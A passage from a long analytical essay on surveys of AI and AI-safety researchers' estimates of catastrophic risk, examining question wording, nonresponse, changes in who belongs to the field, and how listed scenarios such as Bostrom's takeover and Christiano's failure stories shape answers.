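The higher answers have at least two possible explanations. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a specific story more likely than a broader event that includes it, because the story is easier to imagine. Similarly, some respondents to the general question may not have thought of losing control, or may have given it little weight, until the wording mentioned it. The other explanation is that some people took "human inability to control" as given. They would then have estimated how likely extinction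 is if humans cannot control advanced AI, and that estimate could consistently be higher than their answer to the general question.

If the first explanation is right, merely mentioning a threat model can raise a person's stated estimate of total risk, even if they have known about that threat model for years. A study that describes a new danger before collecting estimates would have to distinguish this effect from a real change of belief.

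Questions about timing produced even larger differences. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, machines should reach the occupation milestone no later than the task milestone. But in 2023 the combined forecasts gave an even chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116. They also found that people asked to name the year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while people asked to name the probability for a given year expected it in 34.

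### Concern about particular dangers

The median for "extremely bad" was the same in 2022 as in 2016, but researchers took one argument for AI risk more seriously. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2014 that advanced AI would do exactly what people asked for, even when the result wasn't what they wanted. His argument is close to Christiano's story about institutions that pursue bad measures. Every ESPAI wave has included a summary of Russell's argument. Respondents in 2022 rated the problem as more important, more valuable to work on and harder than those in 2016 did. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field.

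The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority also grew, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

People can take a danger more seriously without raising their total risk estimate, for example by moving probability to it from a residual category, as Ben did. Some estimates may also have risen without changing the median. ESPAI has no question about how much of a person's total comes from the danger Russell described, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

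In 2023 Grace and colleagues added eleven scenarios to their survey and asked respondents how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Two of the scenarios resemble threat models that were named in 2025. One, near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless, is a large part of gradual disempowerment, and 47% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The other, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, is related to the AI-enabled coup, and 73% thought it deserved that much concern. Many researchers had therefore at least considered versions of these dangers more than a year before the papers that named them, so the papers produced less awareness growth among these researchers than the publication dates suggest.

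Respondents may be extremely concerned about a scenario because they think it is likely, because they think it would be terrible, or both, so these ratings are not probabilities. There are also no earlier ratings of these scenarios to compare them with.

Attitudes to the pace of AI development are also a poor substitute for risk estimates. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two questions are too different to measure a trend. Researchers could also come to favour a slowdown because of concerns about jobs or misinformation, without changing their estimate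 of extinction risk.

### The panel of 2016 and 2019

Only one study has resurveyed the same machine learning researchers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first ESPAI wave. They received 84 replies (24%), and after exclusions they could match 49 of these to the same person's 2016 answers.

The panel's timing was well suited to studying how new threat models affected estimates. Its members first answered in May and June 2016, and answered again a few months after "What failure looks like" and the paper on learned optimization appeared. Each person had also answered the question about "extremely bad" outcomes in 2016, and the panel kept the original definition of high-level machine intelligence.

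Zhang and colleagues used the matched answers to study forecasts of when that level of AI would arrive. In 2016 the 49 people's combined forecast was an even chance by 2062, and in 2019 it was an even chance by 2076. The 14-year shift was not statistically significant with so few people. For AI's impact on humanity, they reported only the pooled medians of the 373 people, which don't show whether any panel member changed their estimate of catastrophe risk.

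The forecasts of arrival are one reason to want those individual answers. When Zhang and colleagues compared everyone who answered in 2016 with the new sample of 2019, the date for an even chance of arrival moved by only two years, from 2058 to 2060. For the returning members as a group, it moved by 14 years. Some of that difference may be noise, and the new sample used the easier definition. But the average can stay stable across two samples even if people in the first one change their forecasts a good deal.

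Even with individual results on catastrophe, 49 people would be a poor basis for strong conclusions. They made up 14% of the original respondents and were not perfectly representative of them. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 29% of those who did not reply in 2019 and 14% of those who did. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, twice the median of people who had studied in Europe or North America.

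### The dispute over ESPAI's method

News coverage of ESPAI has focused on the finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Critics have questioned whether that number reflects the profession's views and whether it can be taken at face value. AI Impacts responds to them in its methods FAQ.

The most obvious worry about the 2023 survey is nonresponse, since 85% of the people invited did not take part. If people who fear AI were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how much the profession fears it. Grace and colleagues reply that the response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. That analysis suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

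A normal response rate doesn't rule out bias, so AI Impacts' other evidence matters more. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", though recipients could have guessed more from the links to earlier surveys and the names of some of the organisers. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. AI Impacts notes that they could have seen at most three pages, and only the last of these mentioned extinction. Few people gave up once they had started. Even if the 5% who did were the least worried, and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried of the rest, the median would still be 5%.

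Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Women, people in industry and highly cited authors were less likely to reply. The lower response rate among highly cited authors seems to have had little effect on the results, because 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave "extremely bad" a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. People who had studied in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. Those who did reply gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their lower response rate would have reduced the survey's estimates of that risk.

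Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts describes "a little" as the subject having come up in conversation a few times. This result is the best reply to the charge of bias, because such people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of a passion for AI risk. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal". People who are very worried about AI may therefore raise the mean, but they don't account for the 5% median.

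This does not establish how the non-respondents would have answered. Some of them may have thought little about the subject and considered it silly. Suppose that 48% of non-respondents would have given "extremely bad" a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of respondents. The share across everyone invited would then be 49.5%, and the median would fall below 5%. A difference of ten percentage points between the two groups is plausible. It might change the exact median, but the claim that a large part of the profession sees a serious risk would still hold, since nearly half would still be at 5% or above.

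Two tables in the paper's appendix contradict each other. In one, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability above 10%, which would put the group's median above 10%. The other lists that median as 5%. At least one table must contain an error, so the medians for the separate extinction question are a safer guide to how the groups differ.

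Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a survey invitation in 2023 after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. His refusal is also a small example of the non-response problem, since his opinions are missing from the results. In 2024, AI Impacts tried to find out how common this is by giving people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve used it, and two mentioned consequences they expected such research to have.

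AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents in 2023 considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, and that four different wordings produced medians of 5% or 10%. The variety of wordings rules out the possibility that one badly chosen phrase produced the result. It doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, because all four wordings mention human extinction. The higher answers to the question about control also suggest that what a question mentions affects the reply.

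Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* discusses a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting any dangers. Only 3% put existential risks first. This is compatible with ESPAI's results, because a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. In ESPAI too, the scenario that the most respondents found seriously concerning was false information, at 86%. The open question records what comes to mind first, so it is a poor measure of how likely researchers think extinction is, but it is useful evidence against reading ESPAI's 5% to mean that extinction is the profession's main concern.

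Critics have also questioned the surveys' funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on risks from advanced AI. AI Impacts responds that it has had no trouble finding funds for this kind of work, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan for the 2023 survey in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so readers can check the analysis themselves.

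The last criticism is that people who are not used to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

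AI Impacts replies that someone who thought the chance was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to express a tiny probability. It also argues that people who have thought a lot about AI risk will have come across other rare dangers, yet they give similar or higher estimates.

The point about 0% and 1% concerns rounding, but Karger's result suggests that the graduates may have had no definite number in mind until the question supplied a scale. If so, neither of their answers was a mistake in reporting one. Researchers who work with probabilities every day may be less affected by the scale. The next ESPAI survey could test this by showing the lightning example to a random half of its sample.

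## Surveys of AI safety researchers, and changes in who belongs to the field

People who study AI risk for a living give higher estimates of it than machine learning researchers do. Polls of these risk researchers in 2008, 2021 and 2026 used different questions and reached different people, so their results do not form a trend. Even with identical questions, newcomers could shift the average estimate a lot without anyone changing their mind, because the safety field is small and has grown very quickly. This problem is milder for ESPAI.

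### The polls of 2008, 2021 and 2026

The first poll was an informal one at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the participants' best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median probability that superintelligent AI would kill at least a million people was 10%. The medians for at least a billion deaths and for human extinction were both 5%, so participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. For nuclear war, those two medians were 10% and 1%. Only weapons built with molecular nanotechnology had as high a median for extinction as AI. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

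Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take these results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some people may have meant a blank as zero. They also do not state how many people replied.

Rob Bensinger ran the second poll in May 2021. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. He sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. The number is approximate because colleagues at several organisations passed the questions on. He received 44 replies, a response rate of 38%.

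Both questions concerned the chance that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was too little technical research on AI safety. In the second, it was AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers ranged from 2% to 98%.

Respondents' comments show how much their answers depended on how they interpreted the questions. One person answered 50% to the second question but added that "maybe my answer is more like 15%" on a narrower reading. Another gave 56% but said the answer would be about 38% if the wording were taken literally. Readers later disagreed about how large a loss counts as drastic. Bensinger would have included the loss of a tenth of what humanity could achieve, while others followed the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves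 the term existential catastrophe for cases where very little of that potential remains. Bensinger agreed that a numerical threshold would have been better.

The third poll went to attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs for people who work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people allowed them to publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

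These respondents also had different outcomes in mind. One put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of human no longer existed.

| Poll | Outcome | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
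|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction caused by superintelligent AI | 2100 | not given | 5% | not given |
| Same poll | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | not given | 19% | not given |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers wanted | none | 44 | 30% | 40% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

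### Why the results do not form a trend

The 2026 question covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause and does not mention AI. One respondent's probability came mostly from events such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. The nearest 2008 counterpart to the 25% of 2026 is therefore the 19% for extinction from any cause. Comparing it with the 5% for AI would wrongly suggest that experts became five times as worried about AI. The rise from 19% to 25% is six percentage points, and the addition of disempowerment to the question could explain all of it.

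Bensinger's figure isn't comparable with the other two either. His question had no deadline and included losses far milder than extinction, both of which should raise the answers. But it left out every catastrophe in which AI does what its owner wants, such as an AI-enabled coup. Someone who grew more worried about such coups between 2021 and 2026 could have raised their answer to the summit's question without changing their answer to Bensinger's.

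In 2017 Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent, drastic loss because of unsolved technical problems. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations who replied to his 2021 survey, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on his first question, which was close to that claim. He suspected that the field had shifted since 2017, but the result also made him doubt his original guess. Nobody surveyed the researchers in 2017, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

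No one seems to have polled this community twice on the same risk question. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes an earlier edition of the summit, with about 160 attendees, but no risk estimates from that meeting appear to be public. Organisers of another meeting in 2023 sent a questionnaire to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies. All 19 respondents were concerned about catastrophic risks, but the questions were about the skills and infrastructure the field lacked.

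### How an average moves when opinions do not

A standard formula separates the composition effect from real changes of opinion. Demographers use it to compare death rates in populations of different ages.

Divide the respondents into subgroups. Write s₁ and s₂ for a subgroup's share of the respondents in the first and second survey, and m₁ and m₂ for its average estimate. Write s̄ for the average of its two shares and m̄ for the average of its two estimates. Then, adding up over all subgroups:

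Change in the overall average = Σ s̄ × (m₂ − m₁) + Σ m̄ × (s₂ − s₁)

The first sum is the change within subgroups, and the second is the composition effect. The split is exact because the two terms for each subgroup add up to s₂m₂ − s₁m₁.

Suppose that veterans, who joined the field before some fixed date, estimate the risk at 10% in both surveys. Newcomers, who joined after that date, say 30% in both. Between the surveys, newcomers grow from a fifth of the field to three fifths.

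| | Share, first survey | Share, second survey | Estimate, both surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Newcomers | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| **Overall average** | | | **14%, then 22%** |

The first sum is zero because neither subgroup changed its estimate. The second is 10 × (−0.4) + 30 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points, which is the entire rise. With only two subgroups, the second sum is also equal to the change in the newcomers' share multiplied by the gap between the two subgroups' estimates, here 0.4 × 20.

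The average can rise even while everyone becomes less worried. If the veterans' estimate fell to 8% and the newcomers' to 26% by the second survey, the overall average would still rise from 14% to 18.8%. Changes of opinion would lower it by 2.8 points, but the change in the mix of people would raise it by 7.6.

Changes in who belongs to the field can distort a median more than a mean. If every veteran says 10% and every newcomer says 30%, the median stays at 10% until newcomers are half of the field, then jumps to 30%. The formula does not work for medians, so readers cannot make the correction if a survey publishes only a median.

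The date that separates veterans from newcomers has to stay fixed. If "newcomer" means anyone with less than three years in the field, worried newcomers become veterans over time and raise the veterans' average, even though no veteran has changed their mind.

In Bensinger's survey, five of the 27 people who named their employer worked at MIRI, a small institute. The mean answer to the second question was 80% among those five, about 28% among the other 22, and about 37% overall. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* had gone to many of the same organisations nine months earlier, but only one of the 43 people who named an employer in that survey worked at MIRI. With the same proportion of MIRI staff, Bensinger's mean would have been about 29%, eight points lower.

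The earlier survey had a mean of 23% for existential catastrophe from AI, so MIRI's share would account for a little over half of the gap. The rest could come from other differences in who replied or from the form of the question. Respondents in 2020 had to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Researchers may also have become more worried over those nine months, but the other factors could explain the gap without such a change.

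### How quickly the membership changes

About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, by one count of staff at organisations devoted to it. By 2025 the figure was about 1,100. Technical researchers went from roughly 300 to 600, and people in policy, governance and advocacy from roughly 100 to 500. (These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half of the week count as one.)

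About 64% of the people in the field in 2025 had joined since 2022, even if nobody left in between. A survey of the whole field in both years, with the same question and a perfect response rate, would therefore compare two different groups, the second made up mostly of newcomers. If newcomers' estimates of catastrophe risk averaged 10 percentage points higher than veterans', their arrival alone would raise the field's average by 6.4 points, and if they averaged 10 points lower, it would fall by the same amount. Nobody has measured this gap well.

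The shift from technical work to policy could also have changed the field's average estimate. Technical researchers fell from 75% of the field to about 55%. By the same shortcut, a 10-point difference between their average estimate and that of policy staff would move the field's average by only 2 points. In Bensinger's survey, ten of the 15 technical researchers at the organisations in his prediction answered his first question with a probability above 10%, compared with one of the four people who did only strategy work. If that gap is real, the growing share of policy staff would lower the field's average, but a sample of four is too small to be strong evidence.

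The headcounts are rough. They cover organisations, so they leave out many academics who work on safety at ordinary universities, and one researcher noted that several Chinese groups were missing. The count listed 25 staff at a Cambridge institute, but a member of the institute said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned advanced AI. Part of the growth may reflect a more thorough search for organisations in 2025. But the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

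Turnover may now be faster. A 2026 estimate puts the number of people completing technical research fellowships in AI safety that year at 2,000 to 2,500, about twice the number who worked in the whole field the year before. Many of them will not find jobs in the field, and some will probably take more than one fellowship. MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but how long they stay is less clear. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 former fellows, lists retention after one, two or three years as an open question.

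Departures also make old surveys hard to repeat. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which published the 2008 poll, closed in 2024, and MIRI moved from technical research to advocacy the same year. Bensinger sent his two questions to both organisations in 2021, and neither still has the research staff he wanted to hear from.

### Who enters and who leaves

People do not join the field at random, so its growth can push its average risk estimate in one direction rather than just add noise. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into the field and seven people who lead or recruit for its organisations. The professionals came from policy, law, government, healthcare and other areas, and their reasons for moving included concern about existential and catastrophic risk. At least three had left secure, well-paid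 jobs, which someone who thought the risk was one in a million would be unlikely to do.

Employers then select among the people who apply, and may favour worried applicants without intending to. Five of the interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that reward familiarity with the community, such as knowing its vocabulary or having attended its events. In one survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts, so an employer who looks for people who know the term will turn away a disproportionate number of sceptics.

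There is much less evidence about people who leave the field. Someone who decides that the danger is remote might well look for other work or stop answering surveys about it. Their absence would raise the average estimate among those who remain, and that average would overstate how persuasive the arguments were. But a researcher who comes to believe that technical work is hopeless might leave it for campaigning or give up altogether, and a survey limited to technical researchers would then lose some of its highest estimates.

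A new threat model can change who joins the field. Bostrom's takeover scenario and the work on learned optimization gave computer scientists and philosophers problems to study. Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups involve economies, armies and constitutions, which gives political scientists, economists and former officials a reason to join. They might think a rogue AI is very unlikely and a coup quite likely. If many people with those views joined, the field's average estimate of the risk of misaligned takeover would fall and its average for coups would rise, so its estimate of the total risk could rise or fall.

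It's hard to show that this has already happened. The number of policy and advocacy staff grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, but much of that growth probably came before the two papers of 2025, and governments had begun hiring for such work for their own reasons. Influence may also run in the opposite direction, since people interested in politics write threat models about politics.

Publishing a threat model could raise a community's average risk estimate purely by attracting new members with higher estimates, without any reader changing their mind. Surveys taken just before publication and two years later would then show a rise caused by the publication, but they would not show how the people who were there at the start had revised their beliefs.

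### The argument over the 2026 summit survey

The organisers described their respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the communities that work on existential risk and AI safety. They also warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already believed these risks deserve dedicated attention. When the results came out, critics argued that the sample was more skewed than the organisers had acknowledged.

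One researcher objected that the summit drew heavily on a single circle of like-minded people, whose views he guessed represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. He said the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, gave them memos by central figures in that circle, then polled them and presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders.

The critic's main example was AI-enabled human takeover, a threat model named less than a year earlier. On balance, respondents slightly favored putting fewer of the community's resources into work on misaligned AI, but 43 of the 59 wanted more for AI-enabled human takeover, the strongest preference in the survey. He pointed out that several widely read memos at the summit had argued for this priority, which could explain a result that might otherwise suggest *AI-Enabled Coups* had changed minds within ten months.

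The organiser who answered the critic conceded that some talks and popular memos had stressed the risk of human takeover, and that some people had filled in the survey after reading those memos. But he said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any, though he did not have full data on this. The organisers could test the critic's claim by comparing answers given before and after the memos were posted, if they recorded when each person replied.

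Like ESPAI's ratings of concern, these preferences are not probabilities, and some respondents said they had favoured risks that few people were working on. The organiser's reply also does not settle the question about invitations, which directly affects the 25% median.

Another participant listed five groups outside the summit's core circle: people around MIRI, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning researchers, researchers who study AI as a social and political problem, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The participant who listed the groups doubted that such a large gathering could consist only of leaders, and suggested checking whether each group's sharpest critics of the prevailing view had been invited. CEA had said that for the 2023 edition it wanted a mixture of people who would form useful connections,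 and was not trying to gather those doing the most valuable work. This was a sensible way to plan a meeting, but it makes the attendees a poor sample of the field.

Of the missing groups, academic machine learning researchers would probably lower the average, since their mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI was about 16% in the 2023 ESPAI survey, and people around MIRI would probably raise it. If the critic's 30% is right as a share of people, and that part of the field has the summit's mean of 34%, the mean for the whole field depends on everybody else. It would be about 21% if they averaged 15%, and about 45% if they averaged 50%. The published figures have no breakdown by group, so they can't narrow this range.

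### What a survey would have to record

The easiest improvement is to ask respondents when they began working on AI risk. None of the three polls published its estimates by joining date. With that information, readers could compare the estimates of people who joined before 2022 from one survey to the next, and apply the formula to the rest of the change. It would also show whether newcomers are more worried than veterans, which so far is a guess.

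Grouping respondents by when they joined the field doesn't account for people who leave it. If the less worried half of the veterans leave, the average risk estimate among the remaining veterans rises, just as it would if veterans had become more worried. Researchers can distinguish the two by linking each person's answers across surveys, provided they keep surveying people who leave the field. Someone who changes careers after losing faith in the arguments has clearly changed their mind, but ordinary surveys of the field miss them.

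Where linking is impossible, reweighting can remove part of the composition effect. The researcher weights later answers so that the mix of employers, occupations and joining dates matches the first survey, which gives more weight to groups that have since become rarer. The calculation with MIRI's share was a simple case. Reweighting corrects only for traits that the survey recorded, and it assumes that a group's remaining members think like those who left. It also fails when a group has disappeared. After the Future of Humanity Institute closed, for example, it had no current staff whose answers could be given more weight.

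## Probability left for "other scenarios"

An August 2020 survey of AI safety researchers came close to measuring how much probability people leave for dangers they can't describe. Respondents gave "other scenarios" a larger share of the risk of AI catastrophe than any of the five listed scenarios. Later threat models could therefore have taken probability from that share without raising anyone's total, as scenario C did with Ben's residual. But respondents had several reasons to choose "other", and only one was a belief that there are dangers nobody has thought of.

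### What respondents saw

In June 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a summary of their survey of researchers in AI safety and governance. They invited 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and then give the probability that each scenario was the one that occurred. The answers are therefore shares of the risk and don't measure its overall size.

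The list had five scenarios, the first three of them from Bostrom and Christiano:

- **"Superintelligence":** Bostrom's scenario, in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- **Part 2 of "What failure looks like":** Christiano's story of influence-seeking AIs, which ends with humans extinct or permanently without any influence over the future.
- **Part 1 of "What failure looks like":** Christiano's story of AIs that pursue easy-to-measure goals, in which humans permanently lose some of their influence. This excludes cases where either of the previous two scenarios also occurs.
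- **War:** Humans fight a war that AI has made worse, and their deliberate use of weapons causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.
- **Misuse:** One or more people or groups intentionally misuse AI, other than in a war of the kind just described.

The survey's definition of catastrophe was broader than these five descriptions and covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noted that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented, had one existed. The organisers had meant to include such cases but agreed that their instructions were unclear. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Such a war fits none of the five descriptions, so anyone who counted it had to put it under "other".

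### How respondents divided the risk

| | Median share | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five scenarios | 10% to 12.5% | 15% to 18% |
| "Other scenarios" | 20% | 25% |

The medians do not add up to 100%, and adding them can mislead. The separate medians for the three scenarios about misaligned AI sum to at most 37.5%, yet the median respondent gave the three together 50%. The organisers also asked people to leave out any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means for different scenarios can come from slightly different groups and need not sum to exactly 100% either.

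Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the averages were similar. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents were also unsure of their own estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 ("completely certain").

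The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes further results from the unpublished full report. The median estimate of the total risk was about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would therefore have put the chance of an AI catastrophe from some "other" scenario at about 2%. The post also reports a slight tendency for people to worry more about scenarios close to their own work. Those in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, roughly 15% compared with 10%.

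### The scenario that most of them had downgraded

Of those who replied, 69% said they had lowered their probability for Bostrom's "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett note that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. They suggest that respondents may find Bostrom's scenario as plausible as before but now expect another disaster to happen first.

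If new scenarios caused the decline, the probability given to them did not all come from what respondents had left for "other scenarios". Ben's probabilities for the older scenarios did not change, but for most respondents the probability of the oldest scenario fell, as it did for Ana. Her total probability of catastrophe also rose, but theirs may not have, because some of the probability could have moved from one catastrophe to another.

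The 69% relies on respondents' memories, which could bias it in either direction. People who remember their old opinions as close to their present ones would understate the change. But researchers who know that the field's attention has moved away from Bostrom's scenario may assume that their own views moved too, even if they had always doubted it. Respondents also joined the field in different years, and someone who joined in late 2019 could have read Christiano's essay before forming any estimate, unlike someone who joined in 2014.

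The figure also doesn't measure how far estimates fell, so a fall from 60% to 20% counts the same as a fall from 20% to 18%. Some decline was likely even without new scenarios, because *Superintelligence* drew many people into the field, and people who join because of one argument tend to start with an unusually high opinion of it. Researchers who lost interest in AI risk altogether had probably left before 2020, so their changes of mind are missing.

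### What "other" can contain

Some respondents used "other" for scenarios they could describe but had not found on the list. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett report that most of the scenarios these respondents described in comments had no public write-up. The respondents were already aware of dangers that the field had not named. A later paper on one of these dangers would have told them little that was new, so they would have had less reason to raise their total risk estimates.

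Respondents can also use "other" for outcomes that mix scenarios. Suppose two countries are close to war, one of them deploys an AI system before testing it properly, and the system takes control. A respondent could reasonably file this under war, takeover or "other". The organisers acknowledged that their scenarios were not cleanly separate. Near misses are also hard to classify, such as a rapid takeover by three cooperating AI systems when the description specifies one.

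The remainder is for dangers that nobody has thought of, or at least that the respondent has not. Only this part expresses recognized unawareness, a person's belief that there are possibilities they have not thought of, and it is the part that formal theories of a residual are about. The survey combined all three uses in one number, so the 20% median is not a measure of recognized unawareness. If all respondents answered consistently, it would be only an upper limit on the typical respondent's recognized unawareness.

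The rule about an hour's thought also makes the average for "other" harder to interpret. Respondents who read the instructions strictly might have left "other" blank, since nobody can have spent an hour thinking about the details of a danger they have not conceived of. Respondents who skipped "War" because they had not thought about it enough might have moved its share into "other". These two responses would change the average in opposite directions.

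### How a list affects the answers

People tend to give too little probability to whatever a list leaves out. The best-known demonstration concerns fault trees, diagrams engineers use to set out the ways a system can fail. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three psychologists first published in 1978. The psychologists asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each cause on a diagram. The full version listed six causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems".

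Students who saw the full diagram of reasons a car won't start attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Those three causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%. It only doubled, to about 16%. The other 31 or so percentage points went to the three causes still on the diagram.

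Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, did almost as badly. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of the overall chance that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full one. If this applies to AI, a longer list of threat models could raise estimates of the total risk even among people who already know every item on it.

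Psychologists have proposed several reasons for this. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three:

- **Availability:** the missing causes do not come to mind.
- **Ambiguity:** people may file a missing cause under one of the listed headings.
- **Credibility:** people may trust whoever made the list to have included everything important.

All three could apply to the AI survey. Its organisers chose the five scenarios because earlier discussions had featured them most prominently, so respondents had good reason to think the list covered the main dangers.

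Tversky and Derek Koehler built a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. They judge a possibility more likely when it is divided into named parts, and less likely when its alternatives are. "Other scenarios" names no specific scenario, so respondents should give it less probability than the total they would give if asked about each scenario separately. The higher answers to the ESPAI question that mentioned loss of control fit this pattern.

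Listing options also makes people's probabilities for them more equal. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen propose in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The number of options would then affect the answer, because a person would start at 16.7% for each option on a list of six and 25% on a list of four.

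This effect has held up fairly well. Ding and Feldman repeated an influential 2003 study of it with 603 Americans and found the effect in most of the situations they tested, though it was usually weaker than in the original (Espinosa, 2025, *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*). *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports experiments in which participants could express doubt by giving a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. The options offered still affected their answers.

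### Whether the list shaped the survey's results

The survey appears at first to show a clear pull towards equal shares. Its five named scenarios had means of 15% to 18%, close to the 16.7% each would get if the risk were split equally among them and "other scenarios". The three scenarios about misaligned AI made up half of the list, and the median respondent gave them exactly half of the risk.

The individual answers rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which every respondent divided the risk equally among the six options. Everyone would then have given each option 16.7%, but 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Answers for each scenario also differed from that scenario's mean by 9 to 18 percentage points on average. For comparison, the average difference would have been about 28 points if respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different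 option. Those groups would also have produced a mean of 16.7% for every option, so similar means can come from people who disagree completely.

A weaker pull remains possible. Suppose each reported share mixes the equal share with what the person would have said without any pull, which can be called the underlying share. Write w for the weight on the equal share:

Reported share = w × 16.7% + (1 − w) × underlying share

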